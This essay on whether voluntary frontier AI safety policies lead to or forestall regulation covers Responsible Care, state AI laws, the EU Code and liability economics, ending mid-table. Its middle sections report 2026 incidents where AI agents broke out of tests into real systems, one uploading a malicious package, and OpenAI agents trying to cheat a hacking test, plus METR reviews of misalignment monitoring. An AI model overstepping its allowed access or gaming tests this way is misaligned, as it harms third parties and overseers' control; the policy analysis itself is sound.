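*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared American chemical companies that had signed up to an industry code of conduct with those that had not. The chemical manufacturers' association adopted the code, called Responsible Care, in the late 1980s, a few years after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members had to sign up to it, but the association did not punish those that ignored it. Using data on factories' toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, King and Lenox found that members reduced their releases more slowly, relative to their industry, than non-members did. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can enjoy the reputation that comes with membership without following the code.

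The Responsible Care study is better evidence about voluntary codes than anything available for AI, though it comes from a very different industry. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and journalists and their own staff watch them closely, so a bad reputation may hurt them more than it hurt a mid-sized chemical manufacturer. But King and Lenox could do their study only because a law required factories to report their toxic releases every year. Nobody has comparable figures on AI companies' safeguards, so researchers would struggle to notice if the leading developers were doing what the members of Responsible Care did.

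### A safeguard that was switched off

The best-documented failure to carry out a frontier AI policy happened at Anthropic. Anthropic may disclose more than its competitors, so this doesn't mean its record is worse. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news article on the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August, reports that from May 2025 until April 2026 the classifiers did not work on the platforms where contractors chat with the models to produce training feedback. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there.

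The cause was an internal setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff. It turned off blocking and logging, so none of the traffic reached the company's monitoring systems. Anthropic later had one of its models search all the conversations from the period. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, and the company found no clear case of malicious use. The contractors had also passed some vetting, which reduced the danger. But Anthropic admitted that the discovery made other undiscovered problems more likely. It had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February Risk Report, which it wrote while the classifiers were off.

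Anthropic broke its own policy, since a safeguard it had promised was not running. People outside the company could not have discovered this on their own. The public learned of it from one of the Risk Reports that the policy required Anthropic to publish.

### Models that broke out of their tests

The break-ins of 2026 are harder to classify. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems in three cases, and in September it described a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four Anthropic cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet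 access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. This time AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice until then. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, Infosecurity Magazine reports, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems.

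Anthropic changed its account of its own cases. It told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, according to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticisms appear in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic later judged, in its September assessment, that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

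Anthropic's four cases point to a gap in its policy, which mainly protected against customers misusing a model and thieves stealing it. Neither was involved in these cases. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since suspended many of its internet-connected tests and now monitors in real time the web-search tests that cannot run offline. A policy could have required both measures beforehand.

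The AISI incident comes closest to a failure that no company policy could have covered. A government tester chose the conditions, and Anthropic's policy does not bind the British government. But the model's behavior was partly a result of how Anthropic had trained it, and the company could have required a sealed environment as a condition of the tester's access.

What OpenAI has disclosed doesn't settle whether it broke a specific commitment. Its framework already listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards among the risks it tracks, so the company had foreseen roughly this kind of behaviour. But tracking an ability is different from promising to contain a model while testing it. Even less information is available about Meta and Google.

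Preparing for an outside review, even a voluntary one, led Anthropic to find the fourth Claude case. The company had missed it in July when it searched about 141,000 transcripts, but found it in August while its staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### What METR made of Anthropic's Risk Report

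METR has also reviewed the Risk Report itself. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February. The reviewers' best guess was that the July rating was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. This is uncomfortable support for a safety policy, because the main reason weakens as models become more capable.

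They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to assess how honest the report was. According to iXBT, the model found it mostly candid, but thought one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and objected that the most informative incident had been left out. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair.

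The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. It did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

METR had much better access for its next review, which covered AI that automates AI research. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and that METR also interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. The estimate is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards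 Potential RSI in 2027*, and the speed-up may not extend to messier work that is hard to grade.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

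A doubled pace of AI progress is one of the triggers for Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, and METR's central estimate is almost exactly a doubling. Even a pace clearly above that would not force Anthropic to stop, because those promises also depend on what its competitors are doing, which Anthropic judges itself. Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated research between the February and August reports, as its *Risk Report* (2026) shows, and its redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. A dispute over whether Anthropic is keeping its policy therefore becomes a dispute over what the policy means, and Anthropic wrote the policy and holds most of the data.

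METR's criticism can lead to changes. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

### What the policies have achieved

The biological classifiers that failed on the contractor platforms are also the best example of a safeguard that a company built because its policy required one. They have put the company at a disadvantage. In the reply to Calvin that thezvi reproduces, Amodei writes that blocking nearly all dangerous requests means blocking many harmless ones. He says that biologists joke about this and competitors advertise their more permissive models. A company that treated its policy as publicity would probably have loosened the filters by now. Karnofsky writes that the jailbreak target mobilised many departments at Anthropic, which also suggests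 that the company takes its policy seriously, although both men have an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Amodei's other main example is weaker evidence for the policies. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. He thinks the company lost a good part of a lead of several months by waiting. The delay was real restraint, but no threshold in Anthropic's policy required it, because the company had removed cyber operations from the policy in February. Companies can evidently be more or less careful than their policies require.

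The reporting is easier to credit to the policies. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the danger that the company's models might sabotage its work or act against its wishes. They wrote it as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose, and published it with an internal review and a review by METR. Without such reports, METR would have had no detailed argument to criticise.

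David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned this autumn and wrote that AI companies are not nearly careful enough, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He thinks the problem is the companies' culture, which goes deeper than specific rules or new laws. If he is right, a company could follow its safety policy fully and still be unsafe, and the same would be true of a company following a law that copied the policy.

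### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord that addresses several of these failures on paper. It calls for internal controls, including some to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The accord's external auditor and board committee would also provide independent oversight, which few of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded had included.

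The promises are still general. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the two-page document doesn't define what makes a control "robust", require anyone to publish the auditors' findings, or set a penalty. It allows that turning the measures into law may make sense over time. For now, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the outcome as a continuation of self-regulation. In December, several of the same companies and Microsoft signed another voluntary pledge, the ten "Dumfries House Principles" on human-centred AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* traces the principles to a meeting with King Charles III.

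Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the accord by punishing a company for breaking its public promises. Cato likes the accord's flexibility but worries that nothing in it limits what the government may do to a company it considers in breach, from a fine to an effective ban through export controls. The accord's vague wording makes a breach hard to prove in court but easy for an administration to allege. A new developer that never signed the accord would have made no promise for the commission to enforce.

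## How company policies turn into law, or stand in its way

A law binds developers even if they have promised nothing. Christiano's defence of company policies depends partly on whether they make such laws more likely, and in 2023 he gave several reasons to think they do. The policies give legislators a template to improve step by step. They show what companies already manage to do, which helps officials judge what is reasonable to require. Companies that follow them build the procedures and experienced staff that regulation will need. The policies also lend legitimacy to the idea that AI may require serious precautions.

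Christiano claimed little certainty about this, writing that he was no expert in the area and that his impression came partly from talking to people who knew more about policy. He had also mostly seen the policies discussed where the likely alternative was less action. Since then, three American states and the European Union have adopted rules built around safety frameworks, so the prediction can now be compared with actual laws.

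### The template in law

California's SB 53 is the clearest case of company policies turning into law, because legislators rarely say so plainly where they got an idea. In the bill's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), the legislature describes published frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily. It adds that not all developers report enough to protect the public. The New York legislature put almost the same finding into its RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

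The table compares the four sets of rules. A training run's size is measured in arithmetic operations, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million a year | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models from 10^25 operations, plus smaller models that the EU's AI Office designates |
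| **What they must publish** | A framework, and a report on each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted copy of a yearly audit | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| **Must they follow their own framework?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they signed the Code |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
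| **Can officials block a model?** | No | No | No | Yes, in serious cases |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |

All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

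Most of METR's five components of a good policy have a counterpart on that list, though the one for the response component is weak. A developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it doesn't have to name any condition under which it would stop. California therefore copied the responsible scaling policy without its pause commitment, five months before Anthropic removed that commitment from its own policy.

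The bill's supporters gave up stronger provisions to meet objections, including independent audits starting in 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

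New York similarly removed a ban on unreasonably risky deployment from its law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, and announced an agreement to amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the amended law as largely California's text with several of New York's provisions kept.

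New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but the law gives the office no grounds to refuse a model it considers dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Illinois went further than its predecessors on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 and made it the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents, bars them from having a financial interest in the developer, and forbids the developer to make their payment depend on the audit's result.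 A developer may instead comply with an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits at least as strict. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must show this by other means, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*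 lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

A signatory to the Code writes a framework that sorts risks into tiers according to what a model can do, including at least one tier that current models have not reached. It also promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable by criteria it sets itself. This promise is closer to the old pause commitment than anything in the state laws. Anthropic had already signed the Code when it dropped the pause commitment from its own policy.

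### Fines and enforcement so far

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The California attorney general could allege several violations at once, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fine itself would hardly matter to a company deciding whether to release a valuable model a month early. The same developer could owe $300 million in Europe.

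New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce yet. California's law has been in force for eleven months, and from January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish summaries of reported incidents, without company names. The first summary may be short, because a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

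Under that definition, Anthropic apparently had no duty to report the four break-ins it disclosed this summer. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no concealment. The legislature had deliberately narrowed the definition to cover mostly incidents that do actual harm. An agency needs reports of near misses to get early warning, but the most informative ones of 2026 seem to fall outside the reporting duty.

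The EU's definition is wider and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Code's signatories must report within five days. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the rules. Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and require corrective measures. In serious cases it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the powers cover companies based anywhere, and that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

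The Office used these powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The Office asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Such requests come before any formal proceedings. The European Commission still calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, so it may be a long time before anyone learns whether the Office would withdraw a leading American model from the European market.

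### How a company can comply by lowering its standards

Suppose a company's framework promises not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon unless classifiers block requests for such help. If the company releases the model without those classifiers, California's attorney general can sue it for breaking its framework. But the company could comply with the law by deleting the promise before releasing the model, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

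The three state laws require a company to explain its approach to thresholds and safeguards, and they penalize it for departing from that explanation, but none sets a minimum level of safety. The penalty gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the explanation vague. As the SaferAI team found, most companies already wrote "may consider" about the most important steps, before any American law made precise promises risky. A company can also keep its ambitious promises in a document the law does not cover. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would keep a separate compliance framework for California alongside its responsible scaling policy, so violating the policy does not automatically violate the law.

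The biological classifiers on the contractor platforms were still switched off more than three months after SB 53 took effect. Whether this was an offence depends on what Anthropic promised about those platforms in its California framework. A company with a looser framework could have had the same failure with no legal exposure.

The laws still constrain companies. A company can no longer quietly abandon its framework or release a major model without reporting its tests, as xAI did with Grok 4. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Changing a framework in public invites questions from journalists, investors and legislators, and California protects employees who deal with these risks from being fired for reporting violations. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to demand more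 detail. Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework was adequate, but they will find failures that outsiders cannot.

### Why a voluntary policy can prevent a law

A company policy can also reduce support for regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz report experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that can press for environmental laws. They varied what participants learned about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured support for government regulation. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter public rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

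Officials and activists, like casual voters, became less interested in a problem after hearing that an industry was dealing with it. This might be expected of casual voters, but it is worrying in people who work on the subject.

Voluntary company policies can stop a law from passing without leaving the public worse off. Suppose a law would prevent harm worth 10, and getting it passed and enforced would take effort and money worth 6. Its supporters would go ahead, for a net gain of 4. If companies voluntarily prevent harm worth 5, the law would add only another 5 and still take 6, so its supporters give up. The companies avoid half the burden, but the public gains 5 instead of 4. Any voluntary programme that stops the law in this example must prevent harm worth at least 4, which is as much as the public would have gained from the law.

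That reassuring result holds only if supporters know what the programme achieves. If they believe it prevents harm worth 5 when it prevents 1, they still give up the law, and the public gains 1 instead of 4. The same happens if the programme works at first but the companies weaken it after attention fades. Both dangers are real for AI, since outsiders can verify little of what companies do, and Anthropic's pause commitment lasted less than two and a half years.

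The experiments measured attitudes to environmental programmes, so the effect may not be equally large for AI. The companies in the environmental case also want to avoid regulation, whereas several AI companies now ask for it. But something similar happened in September 2026, when company leaders called for a slowdown and got an accord without penalties instead. Nearly all the leading American developers took part, and Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effect when participation was that broad. The accord may have reduced the demand for law, but members of Congress kept working on the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills.

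### Campos and the charge of safety-washing

In October 2023 Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, made an early case that people overestimate company policies. He argued that responsible scaling policies were a poor imitation of the risk management that other dangerous industries already practised. Critics call it "safety-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, when a company presents inadequate precautions as responsible conduct and gets credit for them.

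Campos compared METR's proposal with ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. Under that standard, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, then shows that it stays below that level. For AI, this might mean a limit of 0.1% on the chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. Company policies start instead with a capability, such as helping people with a life sciences degree to make a weapon. Campos asked why the threshold should be set at that capability. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, nobody can say whether it would be fine for a model to help only a tenth of those people.

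Campos also criticized the lack of a systematic search for dangers that nobody had thought of. He pointed out that the worst accidents in nuclear power took engineers by surprise, and that a company testing only for the abilities on its list will not find others. He objected most sharply to the clause that lets a company continue if a less careful competitor is ahead. He called it the "white knight clause" and said it killed the commitment, because every company believes it is one of the good ones.

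One reply is that nobody can calculate such probabilities for AI. American regulators can require a reactor design to have a core damage frequency of no more than one in 10,000 years because engineers know how reactors work and fail. Campos answered that nuclear engineers also began without good data and improved through practice. He had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that a model at Anthropic's ASL-3 level would cause human extinction. Several estimates were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. These were informal guesses from people worried enough to work on the problem. Anthropic has had models under ASL-3 protections since May 2025, and the absence of a catastrophe since then is only weak evidence against a yearly risk of a few per cent. Numbers like these could not justify a regulation, but they show disagreement that a capability threshold hides.

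A reader who supported the policies objected that Campos was attacking the wrong claim. The reader agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but doubted that this was why people disagreed. The reader cared more about whether putting the policies into law would make better laws easier to pass later, and expected new opportunities for legislation to keep arising as AI became more important economically. Campos thought there might not be time for several rounds of legislation. Christiano welcomed specific criticism and conceded that "responsible" might be the wrong word, since even very good policies would leave a lot of risk.

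Campos predicted that companies would push for a weak version and that policymakers would accept it, because the details that separate a weak policy from a strong one are hard to see. He was largely right about the content of the state laws. They put numbers on the size of a catastrophe but not on its probability, and they let a company write a white knight clause into its framework. But his critic was closer to right about timing, because passing the weak version did not keep legislators from pursuing stronger ones. Illinois added audits nine months after California had passed a law without them, and by December 2026 Congress had bills that would let the government block a model.

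Laws can also create false confidence. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because he thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models.

### What the companies asked for

If the policies prepare the way for regulation, companies that have them should become easier to regulate, but their record is mixed. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws and proposals published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023. In August 2024, when it already had its own safety framework, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

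Anthropic also had a framework, the most developed of any company's, but took a different position on the same bill. In July 2024 it asked for extensive amendments, including removing a proposed state agency and penalties that would apply before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of these, which weakened the bill. In August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

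Anthropic's support for SB 53 in September 2025 was clearer. It argued that without a legal duty to disclose, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. Christiano's prediction could plausibly come true this way. A company that already pays for evaluations and reports has little to lose from a law that requires them, and gains if its competitors must pay as well. The same reasoning explains why companies resist requirements to do anything they do not yet do. Legislators dropped independent audit requirements from both the California and New York bills in the face of industry opposition.

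In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough, and he wanted officials to have blocking power. OpenAI's blueprint called for mandatory tests. Both proposals would give officials more say than any company's own policy ever had, so they would do more than write existing practice into law.

It is hard to credit the policies with this change. Amodei justified the change by pointing to the risks, and CSIS dates the Trump administration's greater concern to the restricted release of Mythos in April, when the model's hacking ability alarmed people who had paid little attention to safety frameworks. The policies may still have helped indirectly. Anthropic had tests that could detect the ability and was used to holding back a model until its safeguards improved, so officials learned of the danger from the company before an attack revealed it.

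Amodei's autumn essays could help bring about regulation or help prevent it. In September he argued for pacing the development of frontier AI, and in November he announced that Anthropic would delay a training run. A company that slows down alone and says this is not enough makes a good case for a law. It also lets a president who dislikes regulation say the industry is behaving responsibly. Amodei's requests are more credible than most because the blocking power he wants would apply to Anthropic. But Anthropic won't have shown much about its attitude to strict regulation until it supports a specific bill that would hurt it.

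### Would the laws have come anyway?

The evidence for Christiano's mechanisms is uneven. There is little serious doubt that company policies served as a template for legislation, because two legislatures said so in their findings. Experience and procedures also mattered. A developer can meet its duty under all three state laws by putting the required information in the model card it would normally publish anyway. In Europe, the AI Office spent a year in technical discussions with companies about their risk assessments before it gained the power to compel them.

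Information about what is feasible made mandatory frameworks look reasonable and cheap to comply with, but it also made existing practice the measure of what was reasonable. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. None of the newer state bills it examined requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which was one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. If the policies gave legitimacy to strict precautions, as Christiano hoped, this had had little effect on legislation by the summer of 2026.

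We can't tell from this what would have happened without the policies. CSIS attributes the similarity of the rules to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaigners helped write most of them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk would have promoted both company policies and laws even if neither affected the other. Governments were also already working on AI rules. The limit of 10^26 operations comes from an order that President Biden signed in October 2023, six weeks after Anthropic published its policy.

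China's rules for generative AI, which Zhang and colleagues describe, date from August 2023, a month before the first responsible scaling policy. They require providers of many public-facing models to register the models and pass a security assessment before release, so a government can evidently require testing without waiting for companies to set an example. But those assessments mostly concern content, such as whether a model upholds "core socialist values". For catastrophic risks, Zhang and colleagues recommend that China adopt the thresholds and planned safeguards that Western companies developed. China's case, though only a partial comparison, suggests that company policies do more to shape regulation than to cause it.

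A proper test of whether company policies lead to laws or hinder them would compare places where companies had adopted responsible scaling policies with similar places where they had not. That comparison is impossible because the same few developers sell the same models to California, Illinois and the EU. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning people to different conditions, but they measure attitudes rather than effects on laws.

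Illinois's audit requirement is the best evidence that a weak law can lead to a stronger one. Legislators in two larger states had tried and failed to require audits. Illinois took the structure those states had agreed on and added an audit requirement. If Christiano's optimism is justified, other states or Congress will do the same before January 2028, when the first audits are due.

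## Why expected risk might call for regulation at once

Illinois's audits may be one step in a gradual tightening of the law, but Christiano wrote in October 2023 that, given the expected risk, "a sufficiently competent state would implement regulation immediately". Expected risk, or expected loss, is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of a thousand deaths. Removing that risk can be worth a lot of money even though most likely nobody would die.

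Christiano gave the conclusion without laying out the steps. They are roughly these:

1. The development of frontier AI carries some chance of a catastrophe soon.
2. Most of the loss would fall on people outside the company that caused it.
3. Companies therefore buy less safety than the public would want.
4. Regulation can reduce the risk for less than the value of the harm it prevents.
5. A sufficiently competent state would see this and act now.

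The argument assumes a competent state without showing that one exists. A large risk is also not enough to justify regulation, because a rule that doesn't reduce the risk is a waste of money.

Christiano estimated that very good responsible scaling policies, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, because he expected strong signs of dangerous abilities to appear before any catastrophe. Developers would then either manage the danger or stop. He told a sceptical reader that this figure assumed international coordination to regulate AI, so it does not apply to companies acting on their own. The reader thought a reduction of about a fifth was more realistic, since a pause of a few years might not be enough to make very powerful AI safe. Christiano replied that a huge industry halted for years over safety would put perhaps a thousand times more effort into the problem than a careless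 one.

Even cutting the risk tenfold would leave a lot of it. Christiano wrote that people could reasonably object to calling private companies "responsible" if they imposed a 1% risk of extinction, and that a pessimist might put the remaining risk of a global catastrophe above 10%. He thought the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to volunteer.

### Why companies buy too little safety

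A cost that falls on people outside a transaction is an externality. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar, applies the idea to AI. When OpenAI sells a product to a customer, the product may harm somebody else, so its price does not reflect the risk.

AI executives have much less reason than the public as a whole to prevent a catastrophe, even one that would kill them too. Suppose that releasing a model early adds one chance in 100,000 of killing everybody in the United States. If a life is worth about $14 million, the figure American officials use when they assess safety rules, an executive's own share of the expected loss is about $140. The expected loss for the whole country is about $47 billion. An executive who stands to gain millions from the release would hold it back only if they cared about other people or feared a penalty.

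The usual way to penalize a company for causing harm is to sue it. If a company must pay for all the harm it causes, it will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without an official having to specify which ones. This approach is attractive for AI because developers know their models better than any agency does, but it stops working when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

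Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion, and a $2 billion precaution would make the disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely. The precaution would save the public $10 billion in expected harm. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected saving is only 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, and it will not spend $2 billion to get it. Raising the damages to $100 trillion wouldn't change this, since the company would go bankrupt either way. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. After a catastrophe that killed most people, there might also be no plaintiffs or courts to hold the company liable.

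Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI companies know more about the risk than regulators do, which favours liability, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, which favours regulation. Whether victims would sue depends on the harm, since survivors of an engineered pandemic, for example, might never learn which AI model, if any, was used to create it. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) supports using both methods in most cases, because regulators know too little about the risk and lawsuits deter too little.

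In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that courts could adapt existing liability law to cover very large harms. They would award punitive damages in near misses, where a company caused modest harm but risked something far worse. A company whose AI agent escaped its controls and did $5 million of damage might then owe billions, and would in effect pay for the larger risk while it still could. Weil concedes in another piece for the institute that this fails for dangers that give no warning. The approach would also be new in American law, and judges and juries would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

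A proposal in Lawfare would make the frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for, modelled on the associations that cover claims against failed American insurers. If six companies worth $1 trillion each shared the liability in the example above, the $2 billion precaution would save them $6 billion in expected payments, so they would have good reason to make their careless competitor buy it. Joint liability would be an improvement for disasters that cause trillions of dollars in damage, but no group of companies could pay for the deaths of a whole population. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws on the history of nuclear power to argue for clear liability and compulsory insurance, which would direct money into modelling the risk and designing safer systems, but does not consider these measures a substitute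 for regulation.

### When a rule is worth its cost

The limits of liability explain why companies will probably take too little care, but a particular rule might do no better. To be worth having, it must pass this test:

reduction in probability × loss > cost

To compare deaths with dollars, government agencies use the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, such as by buying bike helmets, or from how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If people will pay $1,420 on average to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them will together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, currently uses that figure, up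 from $13.2 million for 2023.

If a catastrophe killed all of the roughly 330 million Americans, the loss at this value would be about $4.7 quadrillion. A rule costing $100 billion would break even if it lowered the probability of that catastrophe by about 1 in 47,000, or 0.002 percentage points.

A quadrillion is a thousand trillion, and the total is more than 150 times what the United States produces in a year. The test doesn't require anyone to pay that sum, which would be impossible. The test is whether reducing everyone's risk of death by 1 in 47,000 is worth about $300 per American. People make comparable choices when they pay more for a safer car.

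The result depends heavily on how many people the catastrophe would kill.

| Americans killed | Loss | Break-even reduction, rule costing $100 billion | Break-even reduction, rule costing $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
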